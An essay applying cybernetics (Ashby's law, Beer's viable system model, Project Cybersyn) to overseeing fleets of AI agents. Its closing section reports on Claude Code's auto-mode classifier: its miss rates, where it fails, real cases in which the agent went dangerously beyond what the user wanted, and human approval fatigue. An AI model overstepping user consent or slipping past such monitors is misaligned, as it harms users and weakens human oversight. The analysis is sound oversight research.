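Counting treats every disturbance alike. Entropy also takes account of how often each one occurs. It measures average uncertainty in bits, and equals the logarithm of the count when all possibilities are equally likely. In modern notation, Ashby's entropy version of the law is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K

where E is the outcome, K is the entropy that the surroundings absorb, and I(D;R) is the mutual information between disturbance and response, meaning how much the response reveals about the disturbance.

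The proof starts by writing the assumption about repeats as H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K. This means that once you know the response, you are at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance, minus whatever the surroundings absorb. Knowing the response can't increase your average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). Combining these inequalities with the definition H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R) gives the law.

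Under this version, having many responses isn't enough. A regulator that chose at random among a thousand approval limits would have plenty of variety, but its choices would be independent of the disturbance. I(D;R) would therefore be zero, and the bound would be no lower than if the regulator did nothing.

Ashby concludes that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can transmit, because mutual information can't exceed the capacity of the channel that carries it. He relates this to Claude Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information it carries. A regulator can be limited by the information it receives or by its ability to act on it. Ashby's examples are a driver peering through a wet windscreen and the captain of a ship with a stuck rudder.

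A person who can only approve or reject an agent's action sends at most one bit per case. If she approves 99% of cases, her decisions carry at most about 0.08 bits each on average. That may be enough if the agents rarely make mistakes and she rejects the right 1%. But if they make five kinds of mistake that need five different remedies, a rejection doesn't specify which remedy is needed, however carefully she reviews each case.

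### Attenuation and amplification

If a regulator faces more kinds of disturbance than it can respond to, a designer can reduce the variety that reaches it (attenuation) or increase the variety of its responses (amplification).

Suppose the retailer starts to reject every claim without an order number, and that this eliminates the four largest excesses in the table of eight disturbances. Four disturbances and two responses leave at least two outcomes, and the program reaches that minimum if its cut takes $2,000 off the total. The retailer could instead accept all claims and give the program four settings, which take $0, $2,000, $4,000 or $6,000 off the total. This also leaves two outcomes, an excess of $0 or $1,000. With eight settings, the program could hold the total at exactly $10,000.

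Each approach has a drawback. The order-number rule also turns away honest customers who have lost their receipts. Extra settings help only if the program can detect which one is needed at a given time, so amplification usually also requires better sensors.

Stafford Beer built a method of management around these two operations, and Telukunta and colleagues use them to classify controls for AI agents. Credentials that give an agent only the access it needs count as attenuation, while reports to a supervisor on what the agent intended, how far it deviated and what to do about it count as amplification. The classification is not entirely consistent, because they list tiered autonomy, in which software settles routine cases and a person decides the hard ones, as attenuation, but treat the very similar practice of tiered escalation as amplification of human variety.

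The distinction affects who is really in charge. If software settles 99 of every 100 cases, it does most of the regulating, and the supervisor's own decisions carry no more information than before. Ashby drew a similar conclusion about dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, so far as regulation was concerned, amounted to "just 1 man-power", and added that the future would have to test the claim. On this reasoning, any further control came from the people who carried out Hitler's orders and made many choices of their own in doing so.

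### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator with enough responses still has to choose among them. Conant and Ashby's theorem about this choice is much narrower than their paper's title, which states that choosing well requires a model of the system.

In their setup, the system is in a state S, the regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is best if it minimizes the entropy of Z. According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators has a response that is a function of the state, R = h(S).

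To see why, suppose that when a batch of kettles is faulty, the refund program sometimes cuts the limit and sometimes leaves it alone, and that the two responses lead to different totals. If the program more often chose the response whose total is already more common overall, the totals would become more concentrated and their entropy would fall, so the original program can't have been the best. The best program can therefore vary its response to a given state only if all the responses it uses lead to the same outcome. Such variation achieves nothing, so the simplest of the best programs always gives the same response to the same state.

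h is a model only in a weak sense. A constant function qualifies, so a program that never changes the approval limit counts as a "model" of the fleet if no other program does better. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that a regulator that merely copies the state to its output also qualifies. He also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so it doesn't have to work anything out. He writes that the original paper has what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) concludes that the main result is correct but trivial.

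Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, but call these unnecessarily complex. They also treat lower entropy in outcomes as better regulation, which is odd for governance because entropy is low when outcomes are constant, whether or not they are good. For example, a fleet of agents that paid out exactly $50,000 every hour would score perfectly.

In the simpler of Wentworth's two repairs, the regulator sees only evidence about the state and tries to maximise expected benefit. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and based its choice on those probabilities alone, whether or not it actually does the calculation.

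His stronger repair gives conditions under which the regulator really must store such probabilities:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- It receives information at different times and has to remember the earlier part.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- Later information can pose so many different problems that any difference in the probabilities would change the best answer to at least one of them.

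An agent that reads a supplier's fault report in the morning might have to decide in the afternoon whether to refund a customer, reorder stock or issue a safety warning. It can't know which decision it will face, so it has to remember whatever could matter to any of them. The program that only adjusts the approval limit can manage with one number. The proof explains why general-purpose regulators have more use for a model than narrow ones do, though it doesn't apply directly to real agents because they don't make the best possible decisions.

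Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can interpret every successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. A regulator succeeds if some set of joint states of regulator and environment lies within the acceptable range and the system never leaves that set once inside. When the regulator is in a given internal state, its "belief" is the list of environmental states that occur with that internal state in the set.

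In the integral refund program, for example, suppose any total between $9,000 and $11,000 is acceptable, demand is constant, and the program removes half of the excess each hour, without delay. A total within the range stays within it. With the limit at $60, the program has reduced the total by $2,000, so an observer can say it "believes" that demand would produce between $11,000 and $13,000 at the usual limit. If the limit drops to $40, the observer can put that range at $12,000 to $14,000. The program itself contains just a limit and a rule for changing it, without any statement about demand.

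Virgo and colleagues stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator, and that it may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which works without any significant internal states. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that a regulator's designer must start by building a model.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham formulated in 1976. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes it as a guide to a class of theorems, each with its own assumptions. In the standard case, a controller works from the measured error and must entirely eliminate the effect of a persistent disturbance, even if the system's constants change slightly. To do this, it must contain a component that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance.

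The integral refund program, for example, keeps a running sum of past corrections, which stays constant when the error is zero. It can therefore hold a constant correction against a constant disturbance, and in this sense it contains a model of that disturbance. The proportional program keeps no such sum, which is why it settled above its target.

A disturbance with a different pattern requires a different component. If demand rises and falls by $2,000 each day, the total still rises and falls by about $980 under the integral program, which removes half of the excess every hour without delay. To eliminate the swing, the program needs a component that can repeat a 24-hour cycle, so that it can lower the limit before the busy hours.

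This principle is more useful to a designer than Conant and Ashby's theorem because it specifies what the controller has to contain, but it applies to fewer systems. An attacker who changes tactics when a trick stops working has no fixed pattern to copy, and a regulator that only has to keep errors small may not need a copy.

The 2025 paper connects the principle with beliefs. It shows that, in systems without outside inputs, whenever a controller has an internal model in the control-theory sense, an observer can also interpret the controller as updating beliefs from evidence.

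### Can these results certify AI oversight?

Telukunta and colleagues use requisite variety to argue that unaided human oversight of AI agents fails "mathematically, not managerially". Their CASE framework expresses this requirement as two inequalities, and companies are supposed to check the second before deployment.

The first is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. The right side is the mutual information between A and O. It also equals H(O) − H(O|A), and H(O|A) can't be negative, so the right side can never exceed H(O). The inequality is therefore true of any two variables. If the supervisor is asleep, her entropy is zero and so is the information she provides, and 0 ≥ 0. If she tosses a coin to decide each case, the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 0. No oversight system can fail this test.

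Ashby's law suggests a version that can fail. If H_max is the most entropy the retailer will accept in the outcomes, oversight has to satisfy

I(A;O) ≥ H(A) − K − H_max

The sleeping supervisor fails this test unless the surroundings already absorb enough of the agents' variety. Passing the test doesn't prove that oversight works, because a supervisor could respond to each problem differently and still be wrong every time.

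The second inequality in CASE is

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

where G is the gain from triage, summaries, escalation and other aids. Telukunta and colleagues describe it as testable and falsifiable, and propose that a company block any deployment that fails it at peak load. To apply it, the company would need a unit of variety and a way to measure it, and the inequality's definition supplies neither. If variety is a count, a gain of 4 turns two responses into eight. If it is measured in bits, the same gain turns 1 bit into 4 bits, which is sixteen responses.

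The choice of unit matters even more for their claim about growing fleets. Once a company can deploy agents without manual work, they argue, the number of agents n rises with demand, and the aids to oversight have to keep up:

G(t) ≥ V_agents(n(t)) / V_human

They call the result a "zero-touch deployment paradox", because a company that gets better at deploying agents can deploy more of them than its fixed oversight capacity can handle. Suppose each agent can take ten actions independently of the others, and the fleet grows from 50 agents to 100.

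| Measure of variety | 50 agents | 100 agents | Required increase in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of actions | 10^50 | 10^100 | 10^50-fold |
| Bits | 166 | 332 | twofold |
| Pairs of agents that could interact | 1,225 | 4,950 | about fourfold |

Telukunta and colleagues are right that oversight sized for 50 agents may be inadequate for 100, but their inequality doesn't determine how much more oversight the larger fleet needs. A company could plan for a twofold or fourfold increase, but nobody could achieve a far larger one.

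Agents also rarely act independently. If a hundred copies of one model all give in to the same persuasive phrase, their behaviour has no more variety than a single agent's, and one change to their shared instructions may fix them all. Until that change is made, however, the losses could be a hundred times as large. Risk can rise as variety falls, so limiting variety does not necessarily limit harm.

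The framework also cites Conant and Ashby as proof that an oversight system must contain a model of the agents, and concludes that supervisors should work from structured summaries of intentions, permitted ranges and deviations instead of raw logs. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion because it doesn't address how to present information to people. Wentworth's conditions are closer to those of a supervisor, who has limited memory, learns things at different times and can't predict which decision she will face next. But the case for summaries then rests on her limited attention, and the retailer can test whether summaries help by comparing how many bad refunds supervisors catch with and without them.

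### The variety that matters

A simple thermostat can control a room's temperature with two responses, even though the air has more possible states than anyone could count. The argument from raw variety, taken literally, would rule this out. The thermostat works because almost all the differences between those states have no effect on the temperature, and because small changes in temperature don't matter.

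Ashby allowed for this by giving the regulator a set of acceptable outcomes to stay within. If m outcomes are acceptable, and no outcome appears twice in a column, each response can deal with at most m disturbances. With absorption included, the requirement in logarithms is

V_R ≥ V_D − log k − log m

In the table of eight disturbances, suppose the retailer can tolerate an excess of up to $3,000. Four outcomes, from $0 to $3,000, are then acceptable, so the program needs 3 − 2 = 1 bit of responses, which its two settings provide. If the retailer can tolerate only $1,000, the program needs four settings.

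A regulator only has to detect the differences in an agent's behaviour that affect what it regulates. A refund agent can word an apology in millions of ways, but a regulator of spending can ignore the wording because it doesn't change the payment. It does have to distinguish a payment to the customer from one to an impostor. Someone has to decide in advance which differences matter, and that decision can be wrong. For example, a regulator built to monitor spending won't respond if an apology reveals another customer's address.

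Entropy is an average, so it can also hide rare disturbances that matter. Suppose 93% of hours are ordinary and seven kinds of trouble each account for 1%. The entropy of the disturbances is then only about 0.56 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight conditions were equally common. A regulator could reduce the entropy of the outcomes even further and still have no response to the one kind of trouble that would bankrupt the retailer. For severe harms, checking each disturbance separately, as in Ashby's table, makes more sense than relying on entropy.

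Such a check can reveal gaps that a count of settings conceals. Each of these causes could push the hourly total $4,000 over its target:

| Cause | Suitable response | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty kettles | Pay the claims and raise the target | Returned kettles |
| Fraud ring | Refuse the claims | Many accounts with one delivery address |
| A phrase that sways the agents | Change the agents' instructions | The same wording in many complaints |

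The program detects the same $4,000 each time and lowers the approval limit. Giving it a hundred possible limits instead of two would make its corrections finer, but wouldn't help it tell these causes apart. Three new sensors, each linked to a suitable response, would add far less variety and do more good. The retailer can't fill in the table from the law, because the law, in Ashby's words, "owes nothing to experiment". The retailer has to try each response to find out what it does.

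## Who sets the goals, and how is control divided?

The refund program can keep to its $10,000 target, but the retailer's managers have to choose that target. Stafford Beer's viable system model is the best-known cybernetic account of how an organisation can separate choosing goals from meeting them.

### Beer's five functions

Beer set out the model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), basing it on the human nervous system. He claimed that every organisation able to survive in a changing environment performs five functions, which he called systems 1 to 5. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that these are functions, not departments, so an organisation may perform them informally. In a small firm, one person may perform all five. Beer also gave system 3 an audit channel so that it doesn't depend entirely on what the units report.

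| Function | Its job | In the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operations | Do the main work | Teams of agents that handle complaints about kitchenware, clothing and electronics |
| 2. Coordination | Stop units from getting in one another's way | A shared ledger that prevents two agents from refunding the same order |
| 3. Day-to-day control | Allocate resources and keep units within limits | The program that checks the hourly total and sets the approval limit |
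| Audit (part of 3) | Inspect operations directly | Staff who compare a random sample of refunds with bank records and returned goods |
| 4. Outlook | Watch the environment and plan ahead | An analyst who follows product recalls, new kinds of fraud and changes in consumer law |
| 5. Policy | Set the purpose, and weigh present needs against future ones | The managers who chose $10,000 and can change it |

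In the faulty kettle example, the analyst would see the recall notice and tell the managers that the target was too low. The historian Eden Medina reports in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) that most Chilean state enterprises had no such outlook function in the early 1970s, and that Beer thought most firms lacked one too. The function is easy to leave out because its absence causes no trouble until conditions change.

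Beer wanted the units to have considerable freedom because, under the law of requisite variety, no centre can process enough information to decide each case. But he accepted that one unit's needs must sometimes give way to those of the others, and he left such conflicts to the managers at the top.

The model is recursive, meaning each unit contains the same five functions as the whole. The kitchenware team would have its own spending target, its own audit and its own watch on kettle suppliers. The fleet is in turn one unit of the retailer, so the $10,000 target is policy for the fleet but an operating detail for the retailer's board. *Pathways to AGI* notes that a highly capable system 1 isn't a viable whole, so buying a better language model for the refund agents wouldn't make up for a missing audit or outlook.

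Ordinary reports lose detail as each level summarises them for the next. Beer therefore added the algedonic signal, an alarm named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Telukunta and colleagues describe it as a severity signal that skips the hierarchy and reaches the accountable authority unfiltered. But the version Beer designed for Chile warned the affected unit first, and alerted the next level only if the unit hadn't fixed the problem within a set time.

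The length of that grace period is a trade-off. If the kitchenware team is overspending by $4,000 an hour and has three hours to fix it, the retailer could lose $12,000 before anyone outside the team hears about it. With no grace period, the team has little freedom. The retailer could allow three hours for a gradual rise in spending and none for a burst of payments to one unknown account.

Beer's claim that every viable organisation has all five functions is hard to test because a function can be informal, so an observer can nearly always find something that counts as one. The model is more useful as a checklist for finding missing functions than as a law about which organisations survive.

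### Project Cybersyn

The main historical trial of the model took place in Chile. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked Beer to help manage the industries that Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising. By the end of that year, the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Beer arrived in November and worked with a small Chilean team to design a system they later named Cybersyn.

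Project Cybersyn had four parts. The first, Cybernet, was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and other links. It connected factories to Santiago and let each one send data once a day. The second, Cyberstride, was software that ran on a single mainframe computer and looked for unusual changes in production. Engineers visited the factories, chose about five variables to monitor at each one, and set acceptable ranges. The third, CHECO, simulated the Chilean economy, and the fourth was an operations room with seven chairs facing screens.

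Medina found that the telex network was the only part of Project Cybersyn the government used regularly. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, but the simulator never got past the experimental stage. The team finished a prototype of the operations room that December, but it never became operational. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022) reviews Medina's later book, the room's screens weren't connected to computers and showed charts that graphic designers had drawn by hand.

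The network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike against the government. Officials set up an emergency centre that handled about 2,000 telexes a day. In an article adapted from her book, Medina describes how officials used the messages to learn which roads were open and to send fuel, materials and trucks where they were most needed. One official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike.

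This was a feedback loop, since officials sent out trucks, learned what had happened and changed their orders, but people did the comparing and deciding. Shalizi argues that the effort used neither Cyberstride nor any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He is right that the strike didn't test Beer's design, but he goes too far in denying that the effort used any cybernetic principle, because fast feedback is one. A political settlement, not the network, ended the strike, with Allende bringing three senior military officers into his cabinet.

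After the strike, the government received a daily report on production and transport. The data were several days old, but earlier statistics had taken six months. By May 1973, the system included, to some degree, 26.7% of nationalised industries, which earned half of the sector's revenue. It was less successful as an early warning system. Processing on the first mainframe sometimes took more than 48 hours, and Shalizi concludes that the overall lag defeated Cyberstride's purpose of catching problems before they became serious.

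The grace period seems to have failed completely. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent each day's results to the development agency without notifying the factory managers. In her book, as Shalizi quotes it, the staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project director at the same time. On either account, the factories lost the head start that was supposed to protect their autonomy, which was only a rule about whom to tell first that nothing in the network enforced.

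The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. Plans to build the five functions into individual plants, enterprises and industrial sectors had failed by then, so neither recursion nor the outlook function was really tested. Cybersyn therefore can't show whether the viable system model works.

Medina calls Cybersyn neither a complete failure nor a success. It helped the government get through its crises, but the engineers were modelling an economy that kept changing, and they had only some of the variables they needed. She said in WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People* that the system had worked, "but not as you would expect it to". Shalizi thinks a completed Cybersyn would have been a pioneering dashboard, and rejects the popular description of it as decentralised planning.

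Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the strike. Flores decided that technology could do little about inflation, lost foreign credit or the threat of a coup, while Beer wanted to extend cybernetics from production to distribution, consumption and government. Flores's view fits the record better. The government could learn from a telex network that copper prices were falling, but it could not use the network to raise them.

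### Central, federated and polycentric control

Beer wanted decisions to stay local, but Cybersyn sent all its data to one computer. Where information goes and who may act on it are separate design choices, and systems for controlling AI agents can combine them in at least three ways.

Under central control, one body sets the rules for every agent. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement in business systems up to 2025, with human developers assigning the agents' roles inside a single organisation. Under federated control, each owner regulates its own agents but accepts some shared terms. Under polycentric control, several independent bodies have overlapping powers. The choice matters most when agents have different owners. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that these owners may have no common protocols or oversight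 and may want incompatible things.

Suppose a fraud ring's agents claim $80 from each of 100 retailers. Every claim falls below the $100 approval limit, but together they cost $8,000.

| | Central | Federated | Polycentric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One body for all the retailers | Each retailer, under shared terms | Retailers, a payment network and a consumer regulator, each independently |
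| What they see | All 100 claims, if the retailers report them | One claim each, plus whatever the others share | Different parts: retailers see claims, and the payment network sees the account receiving the money |
| Speed | Fast for a general rule, slow if many cases need individual decisions | Fast within one retailer, slow when all must agree | Fast if the first to notice has the power to act, slow if several must act together |
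| When it fails | One mistake or break-in affects every retailer | One retailer loses control of its fleet, or a problem falls between members | Another body may step in, but bodies may also contradict or wait for one another |

These differences follow from who has the data and who has the power to act. They aren't experimental results.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Ruan argues against a federation built on contracts between pairs of companies. The number of contracts grows with the square of the number of companies, so 100 retailers would need 4,950. This objection applies only to pairwise contracts, since the retailers could all sign one common agreement. Ruan's other main objection, that no pair of companies can see a cartel or a failure spreading through the whole market, is stronger. A federation can fix this by giving a shared body the necessary data and the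 power to respond, but it then becomes partly centralized.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided much of the evidence for self-government by studying how communities manage shared resources. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which groups of people sharing a resource reached 37% efficiency without communication, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose sanctions they had chosen themselves. It also cites findings that people comply better with rules they have made than with identical rules imposed on them. AI agents may not respond to rules or sanctions as people do.

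Ostrom's principles include nested organisations, which resemble Beer's recursion. But Beer put a policy function at the top of each level to settle conflicts, whereas a polycentric system may have no final authority. A retailer controlling only its own fleet has little reason to give up a central limit, which is simpler. The payment network may be the most effective regulator against the fraud ring, since it can freeze the account without waiting for 100 retailers to agree.

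### Separating powers among agents

Ruan uses the term "logic monopoly" for a system in which the same agents plan the work, carry it out and judge the result. His remedy borrows from constitutional government. In the version he and Zhang published in April 2026, agents make the working rules, software executes them and humans judge disputes.

The rules take the form of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Suppose retailers' agents and customers' agents share such a system, and one agent proposes that every claim above $50 should need a photograph. The proposal would go through these steps:

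1. At least five agents sponsor it.
2. The agents receive performance data, take a preliminary vote and hold up to three rounds of discussion.
3. They rank all the competing proposals, with one vote per agent. At least 60% must take part.
4. Software checks the winner against a constitution written by humans.
5. A separate agent fills in a contract template, and software confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

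After that, the software does not pay a claim without a photograph. If an agent submits fake photographs, a panel of at least five humans can freeze the agent and order sanctions. The agent's owner, who must leave a deposit when registering it, bears the penalty.

The proposal also divides goal-setting between humans and agents. Humans set the purpose of the economy, the minimum deposits and the rules for scoring agents' reputations, while agents set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds for particular tasks. In Beer's terms, humans keep the policy function and agents take over much of the day-to-day control.

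The separation is less complete than the name suggests, because the human panel that judges disputes can also amend the constitution. Four kinds of administrative agent run the registration, debate, inspection and contract-writing, and Ruan and Zhang assume these agents are trustworthy. One vote per agent appears to favour owners who can afford deposits for many agents, though the system would flag agents that submit suspiciously similar rankings. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that no safeguard remains if the human panel is compromised and most agents are hostile.

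Their central claim is that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole economy will serve human interests. Ostrom's experiments suggest that reasonable owners aren't enough, since ordinary people managed a shared resource badly until they could talk and make rules. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on the institutions, and whether these particular ones succeed is an empirical question.

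*AgentCity* describes a test but reports no results from it. The plan is to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements: no governance, governance by written instructions, enforceable contracts, and the full system. Ruan and Zhang predicted that the full system would complete more than 80% of its project milestones and the ungoverned one fewer than 40%. They also stated which results would count against these predictions. So far they have run only pilots with five agents and mock contracts, to check that the experiment was feasible.

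Even a good result wouldn't show whether the financial incentives or the adjudication helped, because the full system adds both at once. The test uses fixed decision rules in place of human judges, and its simulated conspirators all submit identical rankings, which makes them as easy to catch as possible. Ruan's working paper also hasn't had peer review. Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, and the paper builds its economy around the NetX blockchain and token.

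*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a related division for financial firms, in which fixed controls outside the language model govern what it may do. These controls cover only rules that a program can apply in advance, while independent monitors handle matters such as market abuse. The prototype contained no live language model, so its test covered the control mechanism but not the behaviour of agents.

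### Who may choose the setpoint?

Dividing control among several bodies doesn't make their goals legitimate. Critics of cybernetic government object that it can present a political choice as a technical setting. For example, when claims are high, the $10,000 target determines how many customers wait for money they are owed. The right target depends on how much the retailer's costs should count against its customers' inconvenience, which control theory can't settle.

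Critics of Cybersyn could point to its factory models, which measured "social unease" from the proportion of workers who were absent. Workers might be absent because of illness, a transport failure or a protest, and the measure didn't distinguish between these. If they were protesting, someone should have answered their demand, and bringing attendance back within range wouldn't have done that. Medina observes that Chilean workers didn't behave like a factor of production, because they could criticise and resist what the state did.

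Beer also planned to put dials in a sample of homes so that people could signal pleasure or displeasure while watching political speeches. He thought this would help the government respond to the public instead of repressing it. But people could use a dial only to react to what the government presented, not to explain a complaint or propose something else.

Opposition magazines in Chile compared the project to Big Brother, and British publications called it overcentralised. Beer saw cybernetics as a neutral language for discussing organisation "without heat". He knew this neutrality was risky, and warned that parts of the system could become "instruments of oppression" if a government adopted them without the rest. In 1973, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

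One reply is that organisations without feedback loops have contestable goals too. A manager who quietly discourages refunds towards the end of each quarter is holding spending to a target, and customers can't object to a target they have never seen. A feedback loop at least requires someone to write the target down, but this defends cybernetic governance only if the people affected can find it out.

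The retailer could therefore publish the target, the approval limit and the reasons for changing either. Ruan and Zhang's design goes further and puts the rules themselves on a public ledger. Publication lets outsiders criticise a goal, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen, and fraudsters who see the approval limit can keep their claims under $100.

Appeals give individuals more power. A customer whose claim fails should be able to reach a person who considers whether the retailer owes the money, regardless of that hour's total. Successful appeals would also act as a sensor for how often the system refuses valid claims, which the total doesn't measure. If successful appeals became frequent, the managers would have evidence that the target was too low. Some customers may give up without appealing, so the audit should also include refused claims.

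The most demanding answer is to let people help set the goals they will live under. Beer eventually argued that workers should design the models of their own factories, since nobody knew the plants better. The project's engineers were instructed to work with the workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never knew the system existed.

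Formal voting rights may not solve this. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research on decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote on decisions through a blockchain. On average, 6.3% of members took part, and the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. AI agents could raise turnout by voting on their owners' behalf, but the paper warns that a few sophisticated agents might then dominate.

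Eligibility matters as much as turnout. *AgentCity* recognises two classes of human principal, those who fund the economy and those who own agents. A customer who does neither would have no vote on the photograph rule, even if the rule cost her a refund. Ruan concedes that further theoretical work is needed to establish when everyone involved would have reason to accept the outcome of such votes.

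## How can people supervise agents that outnumber them?

Someone has to check that the agents are meeting their goals, but people work far more slowly than a fleet of agents does. The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the standard account of this problem. In what he called supervisory control, a machine runs its own feedback loop while a person directs it through a computer. The person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the results. Sheridan and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1960s for remote manipulators, because signal delays made it slow to steer every movement by hand. Telukunta and colleagues credit his book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992) with formalising the subject.

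With AI agents, these jobs usually combine into four roles.

| Role | In the refund fleet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Staff confirm every refund before the agent pays it | The work grows with the number of actions |
| Handling exceptions | Staff decide claims above $100 | Staff never see the errors in smaller claims |
| Auditing samples | Staff compare random refunds with bank records | Staff find errors after the money has gone |
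| Setting goals | Managers choose the $10,000 target | Managers depend on others to tell them when the target is wrong |

### How many reviewers?

Suppose the retailer's fleet grows to 1,000 agents, and each takes 40 actions an hour, such as looking up an order, writing to a customer or paying a refund. If one person can review 60 actions an hour, reviewing all 40,000 would take 667 people. If a filter escalates 0.5% of the actions, or 200 an hour, four people are enough.

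But people never see the errors the filter misses. If 80 of the 40,000 actions are wrong and the filter escalates 60 of them, the other 20 take effect without review. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help, because those 20 never reach a reviewer. The escalation rate also limits how many errors people can catch. If 400 actions an hour were wrong, at least 200 would get through, even if the filter never raised a false alarm.

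Random audits can find the errors the filter misses, but slowly. An auditor who checked 60 of the unescalated actions every hour would find one of these errors about every 33 hours, by which time roughly 660 would have taken effect. Several months of such audits would help her estimate how often the filter fails, but they are not useful for catching individual errors. She would find more errors by concentrating on risky actions, such as payments just under $100.

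An escalation rate of 0.5% may also be optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that measured how much human review two systems needed to reach 76% reliability. Their accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably it was easier to tell which of the second system's answers needed checking. A company choosing between agents should therefore compare both how many errors they make and how well it can predict them.

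### Triage, review tiers and approval gates

Triage means sorting actions by risk so that people spend their time on the ones that matter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions in three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do those that the user has specifically allowed.
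2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. A language-model classifier checks everything else. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

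In the illustrative fleet, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would mean about 3,400 false alarms an hour, and people would need 57 reviewers to handle them. The second check lowers the rate to 0.4%, or 160 an hour, which three reviewers could handle, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The share of dangerous actions missed was measured on only 52 examples, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

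In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a vague request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's history. People who write instructions for agents can reduce such errors by saying exactly which destructive steps they allow.

Telukunta and colleagues propose tiered autonomy for whole fleets. A second AI system investigates unusual cases before any reach people, with agreed time limits for each handover. This middle tier reduces people's workload, but it's another filter that can make errors.

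An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. Telukunta and colleagues would reserve gates for actions with serious consequences, which may be rare enough for people to handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million actions that agents took through its public programming interface, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, the illustrative fleet would take 320 irreversible actions an hour, which six people could review. But Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and refund agents send many of those. The retailer would do better to gate the actions that could do the most harm, such as changing the account that receives a refund.

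Staffing has to cover the worst hour as well as the average one. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical fleet in which one agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and other agents act on the mistake. Staff then receive thousands of alerts, each plausible on its own. Grouping the alerts by likely cause could reduce thousands of decisions to one.

### What people do when agents ask for approval

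In a study of 86 deployed systems that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such oversight can fail well before anything visibly goes wrong. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and stop thinking independently. Another is decision fatigue, in which people start approving repeated requests by reflex.

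Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. A controlled study in the same post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

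The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but people who approve everything quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop may come from differences between testers. Anthropic published these results to justify a new default for its product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss for those reasons.

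People seem to engage more with larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some rejections will reflect users' taste more than errors in the plans, but they suggest that people read the plans. A retailer might learn more by asking a supervisor to approve a plan for handling a product recall than a thousand refunds.

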